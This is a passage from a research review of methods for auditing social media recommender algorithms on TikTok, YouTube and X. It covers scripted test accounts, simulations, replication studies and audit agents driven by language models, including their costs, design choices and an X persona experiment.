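Hilbert and colleagues argue that the platforms can evidently recognize underage users from their behaviour and could use this to protect them.

Xue and colleagues instead varied the declared age, registering ten Italian TikTok accounts as 13-year-olds and ten as just over 18. Each account scrolled passively through 88 videos a day for four days. GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, used the video descriptions to classify fewer than 10% of each group's videos as harmful, although the shares for two of the younger accounts were about 14% and 25%. The researchers concluded that TikTok may barely distinguish between the age groups.

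The researchers' own hand-labelled sample, however, suggests a difference between the groups. Three Italian speakers checked 50 videos from each group, half of them from searches for risky terms. They judged 26 of the adults' videos harmful, compared with 15 of the younger accounts'. Only 59% of the videos GPT-4o had flagged were harmful by these labels, and so many mistakes can easily hide a real difference. The sample is small, though, and the searches came from only one account in each group.

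Xue and colleagues also cite an audit by Eltaher and colleagues (2025) that found the opposite: on TikTok, YouTube and Instagram, accounts registered as 13-year-olds were shown harmful content sooner and more often than accounts registered as older users. The audits have therefore reached three different conclusions about the effect of declared age. The evidence on the effect of behaviour is more consistent, which fits the Knight First Amendment Institute's explanation that recommender systems rely mostly on what users do.

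### AutoLike, between scripts and language models

Most scripts use a crude signal to recognize relevant videos. Boeker and Urman's accounts, for instance, liked videos with particular hashtags. In *AutoLike*, Le, Elmalaki and colleagues (2025) designed a system that uses more of each video's content and learns from experience how to react. It transcribes the soundtrack, adds the description, and passes the text to a classifier, which scores how closely the video matches a chosen topic and how negative it is, each from 0 to 1.

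The learning method is reinforcement learning, in which software tries actions and repeats the ones that earn a reward. The auditor picks a goal, such as (0.8, 0.8) for distressing videos about eating disorders. After each action, the reward depends on how close the next video comes to the goal:

R = 1 − (distance between the next video and the goal) ÷ √2

The largest possible distance is √2, so the reward always lies between 0 and 1. With this goal, a video about dieting that scores (0.5, 0.5) earns 0.7, and a cat video that scores (0.2, 0.2) earns 0.4. The system keeps a running estimate, Q(s, a), of how much reward it can expect from taking action a, such as liking or skipping, on a video with scores s. After every step it corrects the estimate:

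Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [R + γ × (best Q available at the next video) − Q(s, a)]

Here α sets how much one experience changes the estimate, and γ sets how much later rewards count. The system usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. It could therefore learn whether liking or watching has more influence on TikTok's recommendations, which someone writing an ordinary script has to guess.

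Le and colleagues never ran the learning part on TikTok because it would have needed thousands of videos for every topic, and watching 1,000 videos for 30 seconds each takes more than eight hours. TikTok also blocked accounts that watched too much. The researchers therefore replaced the learning with a fixed rule, under which an account liked a video if the classifier's score was above 0.5 and otherwise skipped it. Once an account had liked four of its last ten videos, it skipped through about 50 more so that the researchers could see whether the feed would change back.

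The audit had eight runs, most with about 150 videos, including a control run that skipped every video. After about 100 videos, the account that liked pet videos had seen three times as many of them as the control, and the one that liked sports videos had seen twice as many of those. Liking sad videos regardless of subject made no clear difference, which suggests that TikTok responds to topics more than to mood. An account that liked sad videos about mental health had seen twice as many of them as the control by the time it stopped liking videos, and three times as many by the end of the run.

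These are single runs against a single control. The same classifier chose which videos to like and counted the results, so its mistakes could inflate the effect. If it mistook sad songs for videos about mental health, the account would like the songs, TikTok would send more of them, and the count of mental health videos would go up.

AutoLike is close to a language-model agent because it uses a model to interpret each video before the account reacts. Its goal is to steer the feed towards a topic as fast as possible, which is useful to a regulator who wants to know how easily a child could reach videos about self-harm. An agent that has to act like an ordinary person needs a different goal.

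### Toward the extreme or toward the mainstream

Scripted audits do not agree on whether platforms push people towards extreme or moderate content. One reason is that they compare different things.

| Audit | Accounts or runs | What the accounts did | Main comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibrahim and colleagues, TikTok | 323 runs | Watched every video for up to ten seconds | Accounts trained on the other party |
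| Ye and colleagues, X | 120 accounts | Followed a set list and never reacted | Accounts with a balanced list |
| Li and colleagues, YouTube | 1,000 per condition | Chose a recommended video in each round | The first round against the last |
| Xue and colleagues, TikTok | 20 accounts | Scrolled with pauses of 10 to 20 seconds | Accounts with a different declared age |
| Le and colleagues, TikTok | 8 runs | Liked videos on a topic and skipped the rest | One run that skipped everything |

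Two audits of Twitter from 2021 reached opposite conclusions. According to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), Bandy and Diakopoulos built accounts that resembled members of different communities, and found that the algorithmic feed showed them more niche partisan accounts and fewer bipartisan sources. Chen and colleagues used "neutral bots", which first followed different news sources and then all acted by the same random rule. Ye and colleagues cite that study as one in which the platform showed centrist content to partisan users. Chen and colleagues also found that right-leaning accounts saw more content from unreliable sources.

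Ye and colleagues suggest that X has since moved from promoting moderate content to reinforcing what users already prefer. That is possible, but the choice of baseline could produce the same apparent change. Suppose 70% of the political posts X recommends to an account that follows only left-wing sources are left-wing, compared with 50% for a balanced account. X is pulling the account towards the centre if the baseline is the sources it follows, but pushing it to the left if the baseline is the balanced account.

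The behaviour policy can also reverse the direction of an audit's findings. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms for YouTube* (2025) followed chains of recommendations and found that the videos became more emotionally neutral and less angry, both on ordinary YouTube and on Shorts, its short-video feed. In *YouTube Recommendations Reinforce Negative Emotions* (2025), Habib and Nithyanand gave each account an emotional preference and let it choose videos to match. YouTube then recommended more videos expressing anger and grievance to the accounts that sought them. Both findings can be right if YouTube recommends calmer videos by default but angrier ones to users who show a preference for anger.

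Platforms may also differ. Ibrahim's team audited YouTube and reported a left-leaning skew in its political recommendations, then later found a Republican skew on TikTok.

The rule a script follows can change an audit's result, so some auditors have tried to base the rule on real people. Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2024) combined YouTube bots with data from real users. Ye and colleagues list that study among those that found a pull towards the centre.

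## Tests of how far test-account audits can be trusted

Two audits can disagree because the platform changed between them or because one of the methods is flawed. Several teams have therefore tested the methods. Some audited a simulated platform whose ranking algorithm they had written, some changed one audit setting at a time, and others repeated old audits or compared test accounts with real users.

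### A simulated platform with a known ranking

Nobody outside the company can check an audit's answer on a real platform, so in *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud simulated a version of Twitter. Volunteers' browser add-ons recorded 16.7 million tweet views, along with the volunteers' likes and retweets. Models trained on this data predicted how likely a user was to like or retweet a given tweet. The simulation then built two feeds for each of 6,363 French accounts over 15 days in March 2023. One ranked tweets from followed accounts by the sum of the predicted probabilities of a like and a retweet, and the other was chronological. Bouchaud could therefore compare the true difference between the feeds with what a typical sock-puppet audit would have found.

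The number of accounts a test account follows can greatly affect an audit's results. With realistic numbers, the median tweet was 47 minutes old in the chronological feed and 4.5 hours old in the ranked one. For accounts that followed between 10 and 100 others, the figures were 2.8 and 4.8 hours. An auditor using such accounts would conclude that ranking makes the median tweet 2 hours older, when the true figure is 3.7 hours. An account that follows few people receives few new tweets, so its chronological feed reaches further back. Three-quarters of Twitter users follow more than 150 accounts, but the test accounts in a 2021 audit by Bartley and colleagues followed fewer than 60.

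Short sessions distort the result in the other direction. Ranking reduced the variety of authors in a feed by 30% in sessions of realistic length (a median of 30 tweets), but by 40% in the first ten tweets. Studies that record only the top of each feed, such as Milli and colleagues', may therefore overstate some differences.

Bouchaud also examined political amplification. Across all users, ranking increased views of tweets by far-right members of the French parliament by 70%, and the right gained more than the left. The ranking only predicted likes and retweets, and separate figures for each group of users show that it mostly gave people tweets from politicians they agreed with. Far-left users saw 42% more tweets from communist members and 31% fewer from members of the centrist party LREM. An auditor with only the overall figures might wrongly conclude that the algorithm favoured the right.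 Huszár and colleagues reported amplification for whole countries, so their finding about Twitter could have the same explanation as Bouchaud's.

The choice of measure can even reverse the result. Ranking reduced the number of far-left users who saw at least one tweet from LFI, a far-left party, by 9.7%. But those who saw any saw more of them, so the number of times far-left users saw LFI tweets rose by 34%. The algorithm therefore suppressed LFI by Huszár and colleagues' measure, which counts people, but amplified it by a measure that counts posts seen.

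The simulation treats every session as independent, with a like today having no effect on tomorrow's feed, so it cannot test audits of rabbit holes. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) describes simulations that include this feedback. In these, the variety of items each user consumed fell over time, however much the user relied on the recommender. Yet at the end of the runs, users who relied on it more seemed to consume a wider variety than those who relied on it less. An audit that compares accounts only once could therefore mistake a narrowing feed for a broadening one.

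### Changing one setting at a time on YouTube

*How Audit Methods Impact Our Understanding of YouTube's Recommendation Systems* (Chandio, Pirwani Dar and Nithyanand, 2024) compared audits that differed in only one setting. Each account watched 32 training videos and then a "seed" video, and followed the recommendations from there for ten steps. The accounts being compared acted within seconds of each other, so new uploads could not explain a difference. Even identical accounts get different recommendations, so the team measured that variation and counted only differences that exceeded it.

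The training videos were either fringe videos, with 25,000 views on average, or popular videos on the same topics, with 5.9 million. Switching all 32 from one type to the other changed the average views of the recommended videos by 0.8 to 1.8 million. Switching only the seed video, the last one an account watched, changed the average by 1.5 to 2.9 million, so that one video could affect the popularity of the recommendations more than all the earlier ones combined.

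The number of steps also affected the results. Recommended videos averaged 13.7 million views at the first step and 6.0 million at the tenth, where they came from a narrower range of channels. Depending on whether they stopped at the first step or the tenth, auditors could report that YouTube promotes popular videos or that its recommendations drift towards niche ones.

Chandio and colleagues think differences in method may explain why Ibrahim's and Haroon's teams disagreed about YouTube's political leaning. The two teams used different seed videos, had their accounts watch different fractions of each video, and managed those accounts differently. The seed videos seem a more likely cause than the fraction watched, which made no detectable difference in Chandio and colleagues' own tests. It also didn't matter in those tests whether an account was logged in or YouTube recognized it only by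 a browser cookie.

These last two results could save auditors a lot of money, but they are less certain than they look because each comparison used only eight sets of recommendations. The margin of error for the effect of watching half of each video instead of a quarter extends to 1.5 million views, about the size of the smaller of the two seed effects.

### Repeating audits of TikTok

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) spent about nine person-months trying to repeat audits by Boeker and Urman and by Vombatkere and colleagues. One team's published code lacked essential parts, and the link to the other's was broken. The papers sometimes omitted how long accounts had watched each video. One of the original audits had followed a sports event that was long over. TikTok had also changed. About a quarter of the items were now advertisements, and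 the structure of its web pages changed several times during the work. TikTok banned five accounts during the audit and 15 afterwards, and in Italy it banned them so quickly that the team gave up.

In each test, two new accounts watched up to 250 videos a day for four days, and one of them behaved differently in a single respect, such as liking videos with certain hashtags. The results differed from the earlier ones in several ways:

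| Question | Earlier audits | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| How similar are the feeds of two accounts that behave identically? | 35% | 10% |
| Which action personalizes the feed most? | Following a creator | Watching for longer |
| Does watching beyond 75% of a video add much? | No | Yes, if the account watches it four times over |

TikTok's algorithm may have changed, but the available videos and parts of the method had also changed. In some of the earlier tests, accounts had spent less time watching the videos they were supposed to like than watching the others, and Mosnar and colleagues corrected this. They ran most of their own tests only once, so they could not separate the effects of these changes.

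After the audit, the team used European data protection law to request TikTok's records of the test accounts. The watch histories matched the team's own records almost exactly, but likes and follows were missing for most of the test accounts, and also for ordinary accounts that used only TikTok's website. If the recommender never received them, the finding that watching matters more than liking may only reflect a fault in how the website registers likes. The team learned of this possible fault only through the data request.

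The measure of similarity also affected the findings. Suppose two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two. A strict measure makes them 20% similar, while a loose one that counts any shared hashtag as a full match makes them 100% similar. Location looked decisive by the strict measure, with feeds in the United States roughly ten times as similar to each other as to most feeds from other countries. It looked moderately important by a loose measure, which made US feeds 80–90% similar to each other and about 65% similar to most feeds from other countries.

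### The amplification paradox

Realistic settings are not enough if an account chooses items in an unrealistic way. Several YouTube audits found that accounts which follow recommendations blindly reach more and more partisan or conspiratorial videos. But studies of real browsing found that people mostly reach such videos by other routes, such as links on other websites. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ask why an algorithm that favours extreme content would not drive people to watch it, a puzzle they call the amplification paradox. They propose an explanation based on a simulation of random and preference-driven clicking, which a smaller example can illustrate.

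Imagine a catalogue of 100 videos, ten of them extreme. A typical user values each mainstream video four times as much as an extreme one, and chooses with odds in proportion to value. With no recommender, the extreme share of what this user watches would be:

(10 × 1) ÷ (10 × 1 + 90 × 4) = 2.7%

Now add a recommender whose first list is 10% extreme, like the catalogue. After each round, it takes the extreme share of what the user has just watched and doubles it for the next list. A blind clicker picks from the list at random, so it watches whatever share the list contains. The average results are:

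| Round | Blind clicker: extreme share of list | Blind clicker: extreme share watched | Typical user: extreme share of list | Typical user: extreme share watched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| 3 | 40% | 40% | 2.8% | 0.7% |

By the third round, the blind clicker watches four times as much extreme content as it would by picking from the catalogue at random. The typical user watches about a quarter as much extreme content as they would without a recommender. The recommender follows the same rule in both cases, but only the blind clicker keeps giving it evidence of interest in extreme content.

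The recommender can still be harmful. A user who values extreme videos four times as much as mainstream ones would watch 31% extreme content without the recommender and 86% by the second round with it. An average over all users could hide this increase, especially if such users are rare.

Horta Ribeiro and colleagues describe their model as something like an existence proof, because it shows that one simple system can produce both sets of findings. The explanation depends on the content being niche, not on its politics, so it would apply equally to videos on other niche topics, such as Japanese carpentry.

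### Bots that start with a real person's history

In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used real users' preferences to audit YouTube itself. They took 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans whose desktop browsing the research company Nielsen had recorded. Thirty-two of the histories were centrist, and 93 included far-right videos to varying degrees.

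For each history, four logged-in bots watched the same 60 videos, so YouTube had the same evidence about all of them. One bot then watched the next 60 videos in the person's history. The other three switched to a rule: always take the top video in the sidebar, pick a random video from the sidebar, or pick a random one from the homepage. The researchers scored each video's channel for partisanship and calculated:

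**Preference** = partisanship of what the person watched − partisanship of what the rule-following bot watched

The result was positive for all three rules, meaning that people watched more partisan videos than YouTube's recommendations alone would have supplied. The gap was small for centrists and grew with the amount of far-right content in a person's history. On average, then, the recommender pulled heavy viewers of far-right videos towards the centre.

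In a second experiment, bots with far-right histories switched to watching the videos a moderate person had watched. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40 of these, but a few remained on the homepage even after 90. A longer far-right history made the homepage slower to adapt but did not slow the sidebar. An audit that recorded only the sidebar would therefore underestimate how hard it is to leave a filter bubble.

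This is a much better comparison than blind clicking alone, but it is an imperfect measure of preference. The people in the panel had also used YouTube's recommendations, so some of what they watched may reflect earlier recommendations instead of their own taste. The bots also compressed months of viewing into two or three days, and the experiment covers YouTube only after its 2019 changes, which the company said had greatly reduced viewing of borderline content.

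Hosseinmardi and colleagues logged in every bot because logged-out browsing gave different results in their tests. That result conflicts with Chandio and colleagues' finding about cookies. An auditor who wants to save money on accounts would be wise to retest first whether logging in changes the results.

### Social networks populated by language models

Researchers can also build a fully synthetic network, in which language models simulate all the users and the researchers write the software that ranks their posts.

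Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, built a network of 500 such users, with personas drawn from an American election survey. At each step, a random user could post about a news story, repost something or follow someone. Half of each user's feed came from followed accounts, and the other half favoured posts that others had often reposted. Users mostly followed members of their own party, and the top 10% collected at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users gained slightly more followers.

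The researchers then tried six remedies. Replacing the popular posts with recent ones spread followers much more evenly, but strengthened the link between partisanship and influence. Favouring empathetic and well-reasoned posts weakened that link and slightly increased ties between the parties, but concentrated attention on fewer posts. The other four remedies had smaller effects.

Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without a recommendation algorithm. The evidence supports this for party segregation, which persisted when the feed no longer favoured popular posts. It is weaker for inequality in follower counts, which fell sharply after the same change.

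An experiment of this kind can show that a mechanism is sufficient to produce a pattern, but not that the mechanism operates on X or TikTok, since other mechanisms could produce the same pattern. The researcher supplies both the behaviour policy π and the algorithm A, so the results contain no information about any company's A. The experiment is still useful for testing an audit method, because the researcher can check whether the method recovers the A they wrote.

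The synthetic users may also be unrealistic. The same researchers reviewed 35 such studies in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025). In 14, a main check was whether the results resembled well-known social patterns, without a numerical comparison. Twelve relied mainly on human or model judges, who often rated how believable the behaviour seemed, and 12 relied mainly on data from people.

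Even a comparison with people can miss important errors, because agents can roughly match people's average reactions to posts and still spread news differently. In *MOSAIC* (Liu, Le and colleagues, 2025), 204 people and 204 agents with matching personas reacted to the same 30 posts. The average numbers of likes and comments per post did not differ significantly, although people shared slightly more. But when the agents interacted in a network, false news did not spread faster than true news, whereas earlier studies had found that it does among people.

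Synthetic users may be more useful for choosing which experiments to run on people. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 agents read real posts from X under three schemes for promoting verified news. Moving news up the feed increased engagement with news the most. A comparable human experiment had tested one of the other schemes, adding more news, with an effect in the same direction.

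### Requirements for a new method

Researchers need evidence that any new kind of test account, including an audit agent, chooses as real people do. Comparing average numbers of likes is too weak a test. A stronger test would be to give the agent the first part of a real person's history, show it the items that person saw next, and check whether it picks the same ones. Researchers would need to do this separately for each group the agents represent, and include rare actions such as replies and follows. They should also use usage data to set how many accounts each agent follows and how long its sessions last.

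Auditors should run identical accounts side by side to measure how much feeds vary by chance. Agents complicate this because a language model may react differently to the same post each time. Showing the model one recorded feed several times would reveal how much of the variation comes from the agent rather than the platform.

The auditor should confirm that the platform registered each type of action, using a data request where the law allows it. The auditor should also report results separately for different groups of users, use more than one measure of amplification, and say if the results change with the measure or the number of steps.

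Others must be able to repeat the audit. For a scripted account, they need the code, the settings and the recorded items. For an agent, they also need the prompts and the exact version of the language model, because the model is part of the behaviour policy. If the company that runs the model withdraws it, nobody can repeat the audit exactly, and a later change in the results could come from the new model rather than from the recommender system.

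Giving a test account a real person's history makes it more realistic but harder to control, because earlier recommendations helped shape that history. Running new accounts alongside such accounts would show whether a finding depends on the type of account.

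## How an audit agent driven by a language model works

An audit agent passes each item to a language model for judgement, so it can respond to content that a script wasn't written to handle, such as a sarcastic joke or a new scandal. Some designs use the model only to classify items, for example to check whether a video is about cooking, while others have it operate the whole interface.

### One post through the loop

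Morosini and colleagues built agents to audit X in November 2024. One of their personas is a white woman in New York State, aged 30 to 49, with a bachelor's degree. She is a "Committed Conservative", one of the nine political groups into which the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, sorts Americans. Suppose X shows her account a post in which a state senator promises to cut the sales tax.

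Software that controls a web browser copies the post's text, its author and its numbers of likes, reposts and replies, along with any image or quoted post. It sends this to GPT-4o with the persona, which gives the woman's age, home, race and education, followed by Pew's description of her political group. The prompt lists four actions: like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore the post.

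The model has to repeat the post, explain its reaction and name an action. Here it might write that a supporter of limited government would welcome a tax cut, and choose to like the post. The software finds the chosen action in the answer and clicks the matching button. The like is now part of the account's history, so it can influence what X shows next.

The software logs the post, the time, the feed it came from, the action and the model's full answer, including its explanation. The explanation helps auditors find mistakes, such as a joke that the model took literally, although the stated reason may not be what produced the choice. *D4.1 Audit execution and evaluation methods* (2026), a report from the Slovak research institute KInIT, describes a system for TikTok and YouTube Shorts that also saves a screenshot every second, so an auditor can replay a session. A screenshot can show that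 the agent pressed the like button, but not that the platform registered the like. Mosnar and colleagues found that TikTok's website may have failed to register likes.

Posts can be classified after the audit is over, so the model that labels them can be slower and more thorough than the one that runs the account. Morosini and colleagues used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, to decide which posts were political or polarizing, and checked its labels against 200 posts they had labelled by hand. For an audit of advertising, KInIT gave a model three frames from each video, because some advertising labels appear on the screen but not in the accompanying text. When two researchers checked 113 videos, one agreed with the model about the type of advertisement in 90% of them and the other in 88%.

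### Reading videos quickly enough

A TikTok description often gives little information about the video's content. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) therefore gave GPT-4.1 a transcript of the speech as well as the author, description, hashtags and any text stickers. They tested it on 350 videos they had labelled by hand. Across four subjects, including vaccines and US politics, it correctly identified the topic of 95% to 98% of the videos and the stance of 90% to 100%. Including the transcripts improved accuracy by an average of 2% for topic and 6% for stance. The researchers had found the test videos by searching for phrases such as "proof earth is flat", so they were probably easier to classify than videos in an ordinary feed.

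GPT-4.1's answers were used both to run the accounts and to count the results, so its mistakes could inflate the measured effects, as in AutoLike.

Transcripts leave out the pictures and the music. In *PersonaAct* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues built agents that also receive frames and sound from Chinese video platforms. But processing more input takes longer, and many short videos last only 10 to 15 seconds. KInIT warns that staying on a video for more than a few seconds already signals interest to the recommender. An agent that needs five seconds to decide to skip a 10-second video has watched half of it. Morosini and colleagues' agents have a similar limitation, because the time a post stays on their screen depends on how long GPT-4o takes to answer. The researchers did not treat that time as a sign of attention, but a platform might.

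### How much the model decides

*Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) uses the model only to read a video's title and score its relevance to a topic as 0, 1 or 2. The score guides how long the account watches. Pecher and colleagues use a model to identify both topic and stance, but a fixed rule then chooses the action. An account interested in debunking flat-earth theories watches, likes and bookmarks every debunking video and skips flat-earth ones after a second or two. Such accounts are still scripted, though they can interpret videos well. Their behaviour is easy to explain and repeat, but few people like every video on a subject that interests them.

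Morosini and colleagues let the model choose each action, so a persona can like one post about taxes and ignore the next. X still determines which posts the agent sees.

On YouTube, an agent can also choose what to watch next. *TRACE* (Timmers, Vande Kerckhove and Dessain, 2026) describes agents that first watch a fixed set of videos, so they all start with the same history. The software then repeatedly collects the recommendations on the page, and the model picks one and gives a reason. An agent can keep one persona throughout, draw from several at random, or switch after a set number of steps, which imitates someone whose interests change. It can also ignore the personas and pick videos at random, which gives the auditor a baseline.

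In a trial with three personas, the model's choices matched the persona's stance 94% of the time for the pro-Israel persona, 93% for the pro-Palestinian one, and 65% for the neutral one. The personas clearly steered the model, so the videos an agent watched reflect the model as much as YouTube. Timmers and colleagues therefore measured the political leaning of the whole list of recommendations, giving more weight to videos near the top.

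### AuditAgent and control of the whole screen

A script that looks for a button in a fixed place fails when the platform moves it. *AuditAgent*, a short paper by Su, Chen and colleagues for the 2026 AAAI conference on artificial intelligence, proposes agents that learn to use the screen by imitating an auditor, who demonstrates basic actions such as searching, tapping a thumbnail and swiping. The agent learns the position of each button or box, its place in the page's structure and its appearance, so it should still recognize a search box that has moved.

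The auditor first chooses the platform, the risk to test, the number of agents, their interests and how long they will run. After the demonstrations, the agents search for their topics and like or skip what they find, until the platform has had time to learn their interests. They then browse the homepage and keep choosing items that match their assigned interests, while the system records everything. At the end, the system calculates a measure for the chosen risk and writes a report. The agents choose individual items, but the auditor still sets the sequence of actions for each risk.

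The first measure is for filter bubbles. It compares the number of items on the agent's topics before (N₁) and after (N₂) the agent has consumed such content, where M is the total number of items recommended during monitoring:

**Filter bubble** = (N₂ − N₁) ÷ M

If an agent interested in gardening sees 10 gardening videos in 100 at first and 40 in 100 later, the formula gives 0.30. The system reports a filter bubble if the result exceeds a threshold. The two counts need to come from lists of equal length. If gardening videos stay at 10% but the auditor records 50 videos at first and 100 later, the counts are 5 and 10, and the formula gives 0.05 although nothing has changed. Gardeners want gardening videos, so whether 0.30 is a problem depends on the threshold.

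For unfairness, an agent consumes equal amounts of two kinds of content, such as scientific rumours and serious technology. N₁ and N₂ are now the numbers of recommended items of each kind:

**Unfairness** = |N₁ ÷ M − N₂ ÷ M|

If 30 of 100 recommendations are rumours and 12 are technology videos, the result is 0.18. But the platform may have more rumours than technology videos to recommend. Comparing the result with that of an account that had shown no interest in either subject would help to show whether this explains the difference.

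The last measure tests whether a platform keeps personalizing the feed after the user has opted out. If pᵢ is topic i's share of the recommendations before the opt-out and qᵢ is its share afterwards, then:

**Change after opt-out** = the sum over all topics of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ ÷ qᵢ)

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are identical. Suppose the feed was 60% gardening and 40% news before the opt-out. If it is 55% and 45% afterwards, the result is about 0.005, and if it is 20% and 80%, the result is about 0.38. A result below the threshold suggests that the platform ignored the opt-out, although someone with very common tastes might get much the same feed without personalization. The formula can also miss a violation. If a topic disappears completely, the result is infinite, so a platform could pass by dropping one minor topic and leaving the rest of the feed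 alone.

Su and colleagues describe a system but report no audit results and give no values for the thresholds. Their paper is therefore not evidence that the agents can handle a redesign of a real platform or that the formulas detect real problems.

### Design choices that can change the findings

Morosini and colleagues' agents have no memory, because each post goes to GPT-4o in a separate request that includes nothing about earlier posts. The prompt sets a minimum of one reaction per five posts, but the model cannot keep count across requests, and the agents reacted to about 63% of posts. They also cannot lose interest in a repeated topic, as a person may well do after reading nine posts about the same scandal.

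Memory would make that kind of boredom possible, but it could also cause the agent's tastes to drift. An agent that has read many angry posts might start to like more of them, and the auditor could then mistake a change in the agent for a change in the recommender. AuditAgent's long-term memory stores the agent's topics of interest, which should keep its behaviour consistent.

The auditor also has to decide how much randomness to allow in the agent's reactions. Morosini and colleagues set GPT-4o's temperature, which controls the randomness of its output, to zero, so the same post should nearly always get the same reaction. Differences between two accounts with the same persona then come mostly from X. But this setting also makes preferences too rigid. If a persona would like 60% of posts about tax cuts and 40% of posts about trade, an agent that always takes the more likely action likes all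 the tax posts and none of the trade posts. Timmers and colleagues instead allow random variation and average over many agents, 100 per persona in their trial.

Different models also judge the same item differently. Before the YouTube Shorts audit, its researchers tested three models on a public set of questions about relevance. GPT-4o was right 80% of the time, Llama 3 72% and Gemini 1.5 70%, so an account run by Gemini would probably have watched different videos from one run by GPT-4o. Newer models should make fewer mistakes, but upgrading the model halfway through an audit also changes the behaviour policy.

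Most of these agents work only from a written description of their user. Zhao and colleagues tested whether training on real behaviour works better. They recorded two people watching 1,719 short videos, had software interview them about their habits, and wrote a persona from each person's behaviour and answers. They then trained a small open-weight model to predict how long each person would watch a video. They measured error by dividing the gap between the predicted and actual times by the average of the two, so predicting 5 seconds for a video watched for 10 gives an error of 0.67.

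For the first person, the trained model with the persona had an average error of 0.62. Removing the persona raised the error to 0.63, while removing the training raised it to 1.16. In this test, the persona added very little to what the model had learned from behaviour.

Even after training, the model predicted viewing time poorly. For one person, whose median viewing time was 5.0 seconds, its predictions were wrong by an average of 5.1 seconds. For the other, training reduced the percentage error but left the average error at about 19 seconds. The researchers did not report how well the model predicted likes or comments, because the two people had made too few. A result from two people cannot show how badly prompted personas perform in general, but it is a reason to test them against real behaviour.

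### The cost of running more agents

Timmers and colleagues ran 300 agents for 50 steps each. The model, Mistral Small 3.2, cost less than $0.01 per agent, and network access cost $0.10. One desktop computer could run ten agents at once. The table scales up their figures, rounding the model's cost up to $0.01 per agent. The last column assumes that the model's price falls 13-fold. Roodman and Bye of the research group Epoch AI estimate in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the price of a given level of performance falls by this much each year.

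| | One agent | 300 agents | 10,000 agents | 10,000 agents, model 13 times cheaper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | $0.01 | $3 | $100 | $8 |
| Network access | $0.10 | $30 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Total | $0.11 | $33 | $1,100 | $1,008 |

A 13-fold fall in the price of the model would therefore reduce the total by only about 8%. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates of how fast prices fall, ranging from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. The differences between these estimates would hardly affect the total for an audit like this one.

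Falling model prices matter more to auditors who want their agents to have better judgement. Roodman and Bye estimate that the cost of answering a PhD-level science question with 75% accuracy fell from 30 cents to about 0.04 cents within 18 months of January 2025. Morosini and colleagues' agents made 243,259 decisions, which would have cost about $73,000 at the earlier price and under $100 at the later one. Deciding whether to like a post should take much less computing than answering a science question, so the real cost would probably be lower, and auditors can probably now afford strong models for every decision.

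### Accounts are the bottleneck

Timmers and colleagues' cost figures exclude account registration and the researchers' time. KInIT could not fully automate registration because platforms may require a confirmed email address or phone number, or a CAPTCHA, so a researcher had to do part of the work for each audit.

Morosini and colleagues planned 1,120 accounts, but so many failed verification that they could deploy only 826. Those were active for an average of 13 days. The study had 9,733 days of account activity, 36% of the 26,880 it would have had if all 1,120 accounts had run for the full 24 days. The researchers planned 20 accounts for each combination of persona and profile but ended up with about 15 on average. The smaller number of accounts alone makes the margin of error for each group about 16% wider.

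Losing accounts can also bias an audit if the platform removes some kinds of account more often than others. Morosini and colleagues checked for this and found no significant difference in how long accounts with different profiles stayed active. Auditors generally take precautions against suspension, but a platform that recognizes a test account could instead leave it running and show it a different feed than a person would get, which would be harder to notice than a ban.

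Keeping accounts running also takes work. Pecher and colleagues had 68 accounts on TikTok and had to replace one after the first day. The first login caused the most trouble, and they had to keep updating their software because TikTok's web pages changed. Le and colleagues used a separate phone and account for each of their TikTok experiments.

More computing power cannot speed up the audit itself either. Pecher and colleagues' accounts browsed for about an hour a day, roughly as long as a typical user, for up to 15 days. A faster model would not have shortened this period, because the researchers wanted to see how the feed changed over days of normal use. To collect more data in the same time, they would have had to add accounts.

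So far, agents have not made audits larger. Li and colleagues ran 18,000 scripted puppets on YouTube, about 20 times as many as the 826 agents that Morosini and colleagues deployed on X.

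## The audit of X with language-model agents

Scripted accounts are cheaper, and researchers can run more of them, so the case for using agents on X depends on which influences on the feed they can separate. In *Using Agents to Automate Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, a summary of their audit, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ask how a platform's algorithm responds to who a user is, rather than how the user behaves. X might show a 60-year-old more angry posts because of the birth date on the account, or because 60-year-olds tend to read angry posts. Only the first would mean that X treats people differently because of their age.

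### Same behaviour, different profile

Feeds donated by real people can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither can scripted accounts if each kind of user has its own script. Running the same script on accounts with different birth dates would distinguish between the explanations, but a script that treats every post alike gives X little information for personalizing the feed.

Morosini and colleagues instead wrote each persona once and used it for many accounts, called replicas. For some replicas, the profile details given to X matched the persona. For the others, one detail was changed but the prompt stayed the same. For example, an account could have the birth date of a 70-year-old while GPT-4o was still prompted to act as a 35-year-old.

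The quantity they wanted to estimate was:

τₚ,ₖ = E[Y | C = k, πₚ] − E[Y | C = 0, πₚ]

Y is a property of the feed, such as the share of toxic posts, and E[Y] is its average over accounts. C is the condition, which is 0 for the matching profile and k for a profile with one changed detail. πₚ is the behaviour policy of persona p. τ is the average Y for the replicas with the changed detail minus the average for the replicas without it. If the replicas with an older birth date get 6% toxic posts and the others get 5%, τ is one percentage point.

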